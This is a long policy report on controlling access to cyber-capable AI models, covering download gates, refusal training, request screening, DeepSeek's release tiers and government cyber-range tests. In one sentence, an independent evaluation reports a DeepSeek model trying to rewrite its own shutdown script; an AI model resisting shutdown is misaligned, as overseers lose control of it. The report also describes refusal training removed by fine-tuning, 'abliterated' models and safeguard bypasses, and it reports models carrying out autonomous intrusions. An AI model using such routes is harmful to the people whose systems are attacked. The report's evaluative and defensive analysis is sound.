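# Where to Place Access Controls on Cyber-Capable AI: Download, Model or Use

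## What is being controlled, and the three places to control it

Access controls on cyber-capable AI are rules and technical measures that limit who can use an AI model to find and exploit flaws in software, and for what purpose. A developer can keep a model on its own servers or release it for download, train it to decline certain requests, and check the requests and customers that reach it through an online service. Governments have begun to take part in some of these choices. The choices are hard because people who repair software and people who break into it want much the same help.

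A trained AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model responds to an input. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer that term to "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and the code. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API).

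A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can abuse, an exploit is working code that abuses it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Skill at finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both defence and attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that identifying a weakness can help an attacker exploit it or help a defender patch it first. Defenders also write exploits, to show that a flaw is serious or to check that a patch works. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone preparing a fix or from someone planning a break-in.

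Both uses have appeared outside the laboratory. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and attributed their lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A developer cannot control an open model once it is published, but the provider of a hosted model can at least try to stop illegal resellers from getting around its controls.

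### What the strongest models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. On 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, an account of how two OpenAI models solved the hardest range it had built.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the US firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The designers had left a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but they left none in this one. The aim, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to see whether a model could discover and exploit one by itself. Zorz (2026), in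 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of the protections, including a separate workstation for administrators' privileged tasks, signed or encrypted traffic between machines, single sign-on and endpoint protection. Each model started with a computer on the network and no login for the company's domains. Its one goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, and AISI gave it no help.

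Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The best models were much less capable in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to finish a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI recorded success in 3 of its 10 attempts.

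Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real intrusion. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services directly, although the designers had meant them to compromise the outward-facing machines first. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, which is unusual today. Other conditions probably held the models back. AISI noted that they might do better with more money to spend, better supporting software or a person guiding them. It did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

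A model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework if it has either of two abilities. The first is developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI judged that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. The results mostly concern the second ability, because a test on one simulated network is weak evidence that a model can exploit many real systems.

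AISI ran all of these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. A guardrail-free test, which omits the filters a provider's service would add, is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can get from that service. It is a much better guide to what someone with the weights could do, because they can leave the filters out.

### The three control points

A developer can grant or refuse access at three control points. The first is download, where the developer can set a condition, called a download gate, that must be met before it publishes the weights for anyone to take (open release) or gives them to a particular recipient. The second is the model's own behaviour. The developer shapes this mainly through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. The third is use, meaning the requests and accounts on a hosted service. Here the provider can apply request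 screening, in which separate classifiers check prompts and answers and block or flag some of them. It can also run a trusted access programme, which verifies users and then gives them stronger models or fewer blocks.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division at Google DeepMind: security around the weights, training that changes what the model will do, and monitoring and access restrictions around the deployed system. In this scheme, the later controls depend on securing the weights, because someone who obtains them can often remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

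| | Can the developer reverse the decision? | Does the provider see the use? | How finely can it tell users and tasks apart? | Who bears the cost of mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download gate | It can reverse a refusal, but cannot recall a copy | It knows who received the weights and little more | By recipient; each one gets every ability the model has | Defenders turned away; targets of attack if a copy reaches the wrong hands |
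| Model behaviour | Yes, while the model stays hosted | Only if the provider also keeps records | By the content of a request, with no check on who sent it | Defenders whose requests the model declines; targets when the training fails |
| Hosted use | Yes, for all later requests | Yes, unless it has agreed to keep no records | By request, account and verified identity | Customers whom the service blocks wrongly; targets when screening misses an attack |
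| Open release | No | No | It cannot | Mainly the targets of attack, who had no say |

The decision in the first column can be reversed in only one direction. A developer that withholds weights today can publish them next month, but publication has, as Özcan and colleagues put it, "no undo button". Publication also makes safeguards harder to repair. If somebody finds a way round the safeguards of a hosted model, the provider can update them for every user at once. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls the controls on open-weight models static because nobody has an effective way to update the copies already in circulation.

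A provider that hosts the model centrally can track how people use it, learn of its own mistakes, and cut off accounts. It can also distinguish between kinds of requests. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes classifiers that detect dual-use cyber requests and allow them only from authorised researchers, or that sort requests into tiers by how likely and how damaging their misuse would be. A download gate cannot make these distinctions, because everyone who receives the weights gets all of the model's abilities.

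A control that is too loose harms the people whose systems attackers then enter, who may never have dealt with the developer, while one that is too tight harms defenders. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restriction without other forms of governance also pushes demand towards less transparent suppliers and deepens poorer countries' dependence on infrastructure that a few firms control. Its evidence is indirect. The spread of compressed copies of models and users' switching to APIs across borders show that demand moves, but not how much harm follows. The argument is still a reason not to treat refusal as risk-free, because when a user leaves a monitored service for an unmonitored one, the provider can no longer see that use.

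### The same question from an engineer and a criminal

Suppose a company makes server software that many other firms run. One of its security engineers finds an input that crashes the program and asks an AI model whether the crash is exploitable. The answer determines how urgently the company needs to release a patch. A criminal with a copy of the software finds the same crash and asks the same question.

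With a download gate, the developer judges the engineer and the criminal before either has asked the model anything. The engineer's employer applies for the weights and, if it passes, runs the model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to share its source code with anyone outside the company. A small firm without a track record may fail the same check. The criminal does not qualify and would need a front organisation or a leaked copy. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* warns that even gated models can leak or be replicated by others. Once a copy is out, the gate cannot limit what anyone asks it to do.

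If the engineer and the criminal send identical text to a hosted model whose only control is refusal training, the model will tend to treat them alike, so one of the outcomes will be wrong. The engineer can add that the software belongs to her employer, but the criminal can write that too, and the model can't check. The response may also vary for reasons unrelated to intent. In tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen, covered in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, one model declined a task on the grounds that it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cyber tasks carried out the same task. Booz Allen concluded that the effectiveness of guardrails varies with context and configuration.

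Request screening does no better on the single question, because it looks the same to a classifier from either account. If the provider blocks the question, the engineer's legitimate request is stopped too, which is called a false block. The provider has more evidence when it looks at a series of requests. The engineer will probably ask next for a patch and a test that the crash is gone, while the criminal will want a working exploit and then help using it on other people's servers. This evidence is imperfect, because the engineer may also want a working exploit to persuade a reluctant manager. But the provider can flag the account, investigate it and close it, though possibly after answering the first question.

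A trusted access programme is the first of these hosted controls that can answer the two people differently when they make the same request. The engineer proves who she is and where she works, and the provider lifts the block for her account, perhaps only up to a certain level of capability. The criminal still faces the block unless he deceives the verifier or gets hold of a verified account. OpenAI, for example, still forbids trusted users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation.

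With an open-weight copy, the engineer and the criminal both get whatever answer the model can give. Refusal training in the published version delays them little, since fine-tuning on a small dataset can break it. Both also gain privacy and need nobody's approval. A licence may forbid the criminal's use, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit prohibition. The quality of the model limits both users, as open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, though by less than the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in 2025.

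### The order of the decisions

The developer first decides whether to publish the weights, because publishing them determines most of the other choices about access. To decide, it needs to test the model without guardrails, since the public would either receive it without them or soon be able to remove them. The effect of withholding the weights also depends on other developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

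If the model stays hosted, the provider next decides which cyber requests it should decline regardless of who sends them. Broad refusal training makes later exemptions awkward, since lifting a filter for a verified engineer does not help her if the model itself still declines. The provider then needs a second, more permissive model for such users, an approach OpenAI took in February 2026 with an invitation-only programme for security researchers. With narrow refusal training, more depends on the provider's next decision, which is what to screen and how many false blocks to accept to stop more attacks.

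Exemptions come after screening, when the provider knows which blocks affect legitimate work and can decide who may have them lifted and on what proof. The final decision is who gets early access. A provider can give selected defenders a model before the public gets it, so that they can find and patch flaws before attackers gain the same ability. The provider therefore needs a way to verify defenders before the launch.

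## Deciding whether a model's weights may be downloaded

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that normally publishes its models' weights, issued a policy on 3 December 2026 describing when it would withhold them. In an undated account of how its models work, DeepSeek says it releases all of its weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute them. Under the new policy, some future models might be available only through DeepSeek's website and API.

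The policy document, a 12-page summary of an internal framework, disappeared from DeepSeek's website within a day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). Users had already saved copies. The report gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy or only taken down the text.

### DeepSeek's procedure

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, so a model approved for the hosted service does not automatically qualify for open release. The hosted service's filters do not come with the weights.

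The assessment covers four domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, large-scale harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article in the technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account of the procedure. In each domain, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's own tendencies are less reassuring for cyberattacks than for loss of control, because an attacker who has the weights can direct the model to do things it wouldn't tend to do on its own.

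DeepSeek then gives the model a tier in each domain, by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with leading models that other companies offer only as hosted services. It does not use an overall benchmark ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out. Write *c* for the new model's ability in one domain, *o* for that of the strongest open-weight model and *f* for that of the leading hosted model. The tiers are then roughly:

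- L1, if *c* < *o*. DeepSeek may host the model and publish its weights after the ordinary safety assessment.
- L2, if *o* ≤ *c* < *f*. DeepSeek must first carry out a red-line analysis, which compares the model's remaining risk with a limit that the company does not want to cross. It must also meet three further conditions.
- L3, if *c* ≥ *f*. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which it must record internally.

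程 lists the three conditions at L2: strict use of the policy's safeguards, with a preference for those that still work after release; a completed guardrail-free test, with consideration of a staged release; and explicit approval from DeepSeek's AI ethics committee. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must take the guardrail-free test, whatever its tier. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, L3 also requires the committee's approval.

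DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. There are five kinds of red line across the four domains. 观察者网 explains that each takes account of where people will run the model, who might pose a threat and what the model would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

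### An invented model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model called Heron. The model and the scores below are invented. The scores run from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more dangerous ability, and come from tests run without the hosted service's filters.

| Domain | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Heron | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 58 | 81 | 84 | L3 |
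| Chemical and biological risks | 49 | 70 | 38 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 62 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 64 | 33 | L1 |

Heron averages about 51 across the four domains and the strongest open-weight models average about 52, so an overall ranking would put Heron just behind models that anyone can already download. Rating each domain separately shows that Heron is better at cyberattacks than the leading hosted model.

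With its filters on, the hosted service blocks most of the cyber test tasks, and Heron's score falls to 30. DeepSeek approves hosting on that basis. The score of 84 still applies to the weights, so the evaluators do a red-line analysis, asking, for example, whether a criminal with little training could use Heron to break into hospital networks. They conclude that he probably could. Since this leaves no safety margin, DeepSeek withholds the weights.

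The company then trains a second version with much less material on writing exploits. This version scores 66 for cyberattacks and is L2. It needs a new red-line analysis, the safeguards, a guardrail-free test and the committee's approval, and the committee might ask DeepSeek to host it for some months before publishing the weights. Security engineers could download this version, but it would help them less than the first because the change in training also removed some abilities they use.

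### Why DeepSeek still wants to publish

DeepSeek intends the tiers to preserve open release. According to 程, it argues that published weights speed up academic research and economic innovation, let outsiders inspect and verify a model's behaviour, and allow organisations to keep their data on their own premises. DeepSeek also argues that defences users can customise complement closed systems and make everyone less dependent on a single point of failure.

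For security work, local use is probably the most important of these reasons. It keeps source code private and prevents a provider's filter from stopping an engineer halfway through an emergency repair. The argument about inspection is sound but limited, because weights alone don't reveal what a developer trained the model on. It is harder to say how much extra risk these benefits would justify. The tiers rank models only by dangerous ability, so the people who decide have to use their own judgement to account for the benefits to defenders.

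### A threshold that moves with competitors' releases

The comparison with the strongest open-weight model makes sense if the concern is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what is already possible. If criminals can already download a model that scores 58 for cyberattacks, releasing another that scores 55 would help them little, and withholding it would mainly inconvenience defenders.

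But a moving threshold can loosen without any improvement in safety. Suppose a competitor publishes a model that scores 70. The second version of Heron, which scores 66, drops from L2 to L1 although nobody has changed it, and it no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. If the competitor should never have published its model, its mistake has weakened DeepSeek's review. DeepSeek could still stop an L1 model if it judged the risk unacceptable, but L1 doesn't require as close a review.

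L1 releases can't raise the threshold, because they are by definition weaker than the best open model. The threshold rises only when somebody publishes a model at L2 or above, either after a review like DeepSeek's or under another company's looser rules. It could still rise through a series of releases that each look minor beside the last. DeepSeek has some protection against this, since its evaluators must record the cumulative contribution to each harm as well as the marginal one.

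The threshold for L3 is harder to defend on grounds of marginal risk. If the leading hosted model improves from 81 to 90, the original Heron falls from L3 to L2, and the explicit ban on releasing weights without a documented margin no longer applies to it. But Heron's weights are no safer to publish than before, because the hosted model's provider still controls who uses that model and how.

Comparing the two is also difficult in practice. DeepSeek can usually test a competitor's hosted model only through the competitor's service, where filters may lower the model's score. An unfiltered Heron could then reach L3 sooner than it would if both models were tested under the same conditions. This error is on the cautious side, but it makes Heron's tier depend partly on how strictly the competitor filters requests.

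The red lines could correct for a drifting threshold, because they concern the harm a model could do rather than its rank. However, DeepSeek has not given them fixed numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement and makes no commitment to publish its full margin analyses. Judgement has some advantages over a fixed limit, because no benchmark score reliably predicts how many attacks will follow a release, and a fixed limit would soon be out of date if the test became too easy. But outsiders cannot check whether DeepSeek applied its own rule correctly. Heron scored 84, three points above the leading hosted model. If the test is accurate only to within five points, the company has to choose which tier applies and then decide how much margin is "sufficient".

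### Who checks the decision

The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek also requires its model evaluators to be organisationally independent of the people who release the models. This should reduce the pressure on evaluators to find a model safe, but both groups still work for a company that benefits from the release. 刘 doubts whether developers will keep the commitments they set themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

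This problem is older than DeepSeek's policy. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether developers followed their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Their example was Meta, which had released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro-0813 model independently, and the results appeared on 25 November 2026. ChinaTechNews reports that in Concordia's testing a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active. The finding concerns loss of control rather than cyberattacks, but it supports DeepSeek's decision to test without guardrails, because a test of the hosted service would have missed much of the behaviour.

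Future model cards, the public descriptions that accompany DeepSeek's models, must summarise the evaluations, including external ones, and give the reasons for the release. Readers could then criticise the decision, but by that time anyone could have copied the weights.

### Testing the worst case before release

A guardrail-free test leaves the model's refusal training in place, so a model that declines to write an exploit during the test may look less capable than it would after an attacker has retrained it. OpenAI tried to measure that difference in August 2025, before releasing two open-weight models called gpt-oss, and described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

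OpenAI's researchers simulated a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, first to make the larger gpt-oss model comply with harmful requests and then to train it for dangerous tasks. OpenAI called this method malicious fine-tuning. For cyber misuse, they trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They also trained a version for biological misuse, with access to a web browser.

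Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on the tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had already judged o3's cyber capability to be below "High", the level just below "Critical" in its safety framework. In biology, the altered model slightly outperformed some existing open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that it did not substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

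OpenAI's reasoning relied on both a comparison with other models and a danger threshold that did not depend on competitors' releases. The comparison was reassuring only because o3 was below that threshold. By December 2026, OpenAI had rated two of the leading hosted models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical", so a new open-weight model could perform worse than the best hosted model and still be very dangerous.

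Even a careful worst-case test measures only what one team could do with the methods of the time. Attackers who keep the weights can try again later with better training methods and tools, so the result is a minimum estimate of what the model could eventually do. Some developers have turned to weakening models before release, and 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models. How useful these measures are depends on whether attackers can restore the lost ability, and testing that requires the same kind of hostile retraining that OpenAI tried.

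### Gates on individual recipients

A developer that doesn't want to publish weights to everyone can give them to selected people. The least restrictive control is a licence that users must accept before downloading. On Hugging Face, a large repository for open models, a publisher can require users to share their contact details and agree to terms, and the site can then grant access automatically. This gives the publisher a list of names and perhaps a basis for legal action, but it stops few people who are willing to lie.

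Manual approval is slower and more selective because the publisher reads each application and can ask about the applicant's employer and intended use. A research-only release goes further by limiting the weights to approved researchers and forbidding commercial use.

All three gates depend on every recipient keeping the weights private. One recipient can defeat them by leaking the weights or by protecting them too poorly to prevent theft. Suppose each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. For *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% with 100 recipients and about 95% with 3,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but the risk grows with the number of recipients, so a gate can work for a small group of partners with good security and fail for a research community.

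Meta discovered this in 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models. On 24 February it announced that it would give the weights to researchers case by case, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Users shared the files directly between their computers, so Meta had no central copy to remove. It asked websites to take down copies, which could slow the spread but not reverse it. Checking applicants would then have been useless, because anyone Meta rejected could get the weights elsewhere.

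DeepSeek usually releases weights under the MIT License, which allows anyone who receives them to pass them on, so a recipient gate would be almost pointless. According to 程, the policy calls for licence and acceptable-use terms that cover each kind of harm. The MIT License doesn't restrict what the weights are used for, so DeepSeek would have to add such terms separately or use another licence for riskier models.

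### What a staged release can still do

A developer can also release a model in stages and learn from each stage before deciding on the next. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use for spam and disinformation. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), in February and larger ones in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

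During those nine months, OpenAI studied with outside researchers how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. It also watched for misuse of the smaller versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of any, and it published the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University had already trained and released a model of the same size in August, so OpenAI could not have kept the ability scarce for much longer.

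The staged release of GPT-2 is weak evidence that staging prevents harm, because the model was far less dangerous than people feared and no one can know what an immediate release would have caused. It does show that a developer can release smaller models first and leave the decisions about larger ones open. This is useful only if the developer learns something about the larger models from the earlier releases. A small model may be unable to write a working exploit when a larger one can, and the developer would then learn little about the larger model from months of harmless use of the small one.

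Hosting a cyber-capable model first would make more sense than releasing its weights immediately. The provider can observe how people misuse the model, improve its tests and give software makers time to patch the flaws the model finds, all before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. Other open models may catch up within months, which limits how long the provider can wait. The developer also has to be free to decide whether to move to the next stage. If it has promised a publication date, it will find it hard to delay or cancel the release when it discovers a problem.

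### A proposal for tiers across the industry

*Beyond the Binary*, which Özcan and colleagues wrote more than a year before DeepSeek's policy, proposes tiers of openness for the whole industry. Developers would open a model only if they had credible evidence that they could effectively mitigate its risks, and they would need stronger evidence for models that could be more dangerous. Otherwise, they would withhold the model or restrict access to it. Ideology, precedent and commercial pressure would not count as reasons to open a model.

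The proposal is aimed at advanced general-purpose models, not all models with downloadable weights. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that size is an imperfect guide to ability, but a difference that large suggests that the same restrictions would be excessive for some models or inadequate for others.

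DeepSeek's tiers put part of this idea into practice, with two important differences. Özcan and colleagues would have outside bodies help assess models and set risk thresholds, and governments help enforce safeguards, whereas DeepSeek does most of this itself. They also ask that a model be shown to be safe, but at L1 DeepSeek presumes that a model is fit to publish if it is weaker than an existing one and passes the ordinary assessment, even if the existing model was never safe to release.

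Demonstrated safety may be too strict a requirement for a model that can write exploits. Safeguards that attackers can remove provide little evidence that the weights are safe, so a strict regulator might never approve a highly capable model, however useful it was to defenders. Özcan and colleagues answer the more general objection that no catastrophe has yet occurred by pointing out that waiting for clear evidence of harm could itself be harmful. That is a good reason to test before release, but it doesn't determine how much risk to accept. Their scheme would also need support in every country with a capable developer.

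## What happens after weights are released openly

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still monitor use, ban users, update filters and withdraw the model, but only on its own hosted service. Frank Teruel, chief operating officer of the security company Arkose Labs, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that the leading laboratories can put classifiers in front of dangerous abilities, but "the copies already downloaded never will" have them.

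Other companies also host open models, since many users lack the hardware to run a large one. These hosts could screen requests and close accounts much as the developer does, but a customer turned away by one host can try another. Lambert (2026) noted in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* that at least two companies sell API access to "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

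Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. It wanted time to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at writing exploits.

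The delay seems to have added little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic published that work and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result. But GLM-5.3 also refused none of the offensive tasks that the security research firm Irregular tested it on, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

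### Why defenders want the weights

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes several practical benefits of open models besides data privacy. An organisation can adapt an open model to a particular job and pays only for computing. Nobody else can change or retire its copy, so if a company builds a bug-scanning system around the model, an update won't suddenly block its requests.

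Hugging Face needed this independence in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during an internal OpenAI test. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company turned to a Chinese model because the guardrails on US models had obstructed its defence. The model was GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Investigating an attack usually means showing a model the attacker's commands and code, which a filter can misclassify as a request for help with an attack.

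The think tank ORF Middle East concludes from the case that, for most states and companies, open models may be the only realistic basis for cyber defence in the near term. It argues that access to the most cyber-capable American models is limited to a few hundred approved organisations, and that nobody can draw up such a list knowing who will be attacked next. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, a critic named Papadatos called this claim overstated.

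The case is good evidence that a defender may need a permissive model at short notice. It is weaker evidence about defenders in general, because Hugging Face specializes in open models and few victims have staff who could set up a large model during an attack. A provider that lifted its blocks within minutes for a verified victim might have helped just as much.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

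If open models are some months behind hosted ones, defenders with access to the hosted models have those months to prepare. AISI measured this lag by finding the hosted model that performed about as well as an open one, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the most capable models of the time. The lag was 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

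One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI classed 18 tasks as suitable for a technical non-expert, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

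The other main test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to finish in April. AISI estimates that the attack, which crosses about 20 machines, would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

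DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was itself behind the frontier. V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks, even though AISI's headline figure covers both open models.

The open models were much cheaper to run. The costs below use the developers' advertised prices.

| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
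|---|---|---|
| One run on the 32-step network | GLM-5.2: about $46 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 |
| One run on the 32-step network | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

The narrow tasks give the fairer cost comparison, because both models in each pair solved them every time. A $1.19 run on the network is poor value if the model gets stuck early. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its real costs may have differed. Someone who runs a model privately also has to pay for the hardware.

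AISI did little to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from narrow tasks because it has only a few networks. When a model stalls on one, AISI can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

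The study also couldn't predict what the next open models would be able to do. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a June article in the security newsletter Risky Business, had nevertheless argued that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference.

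### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next official test suggested that this was premature. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were released in late July. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit for each of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

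On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its 10 runs, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. By then, the best publicly released hosted models were finishing 6 or 7 runs in 10, so the lag seems longer when measured by reliability than by first success.

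An attacker who can retry may care more about succeeding once than about the success rate per run. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 90% for 22 runs. But the 10% is a rough estimate from 10 runs, and on a real network each failure could alert the defenders.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. AsiaOne reports that NIST put it about four months behind leading US systems. CAISI had earlier found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was also four months older than GLM-5.2, so these assessments don't show the lag shrinking over the summer.

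Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the newest estimate, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the hosted frontier, compared with NIST's four. It uses the Cyber ECI, an index of cyber ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two estimates probably differ because they rely on different tests, and GLM-5.3's results vary from test to test. In Anthropic's tests, it developed working attacks in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Mythos. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical.

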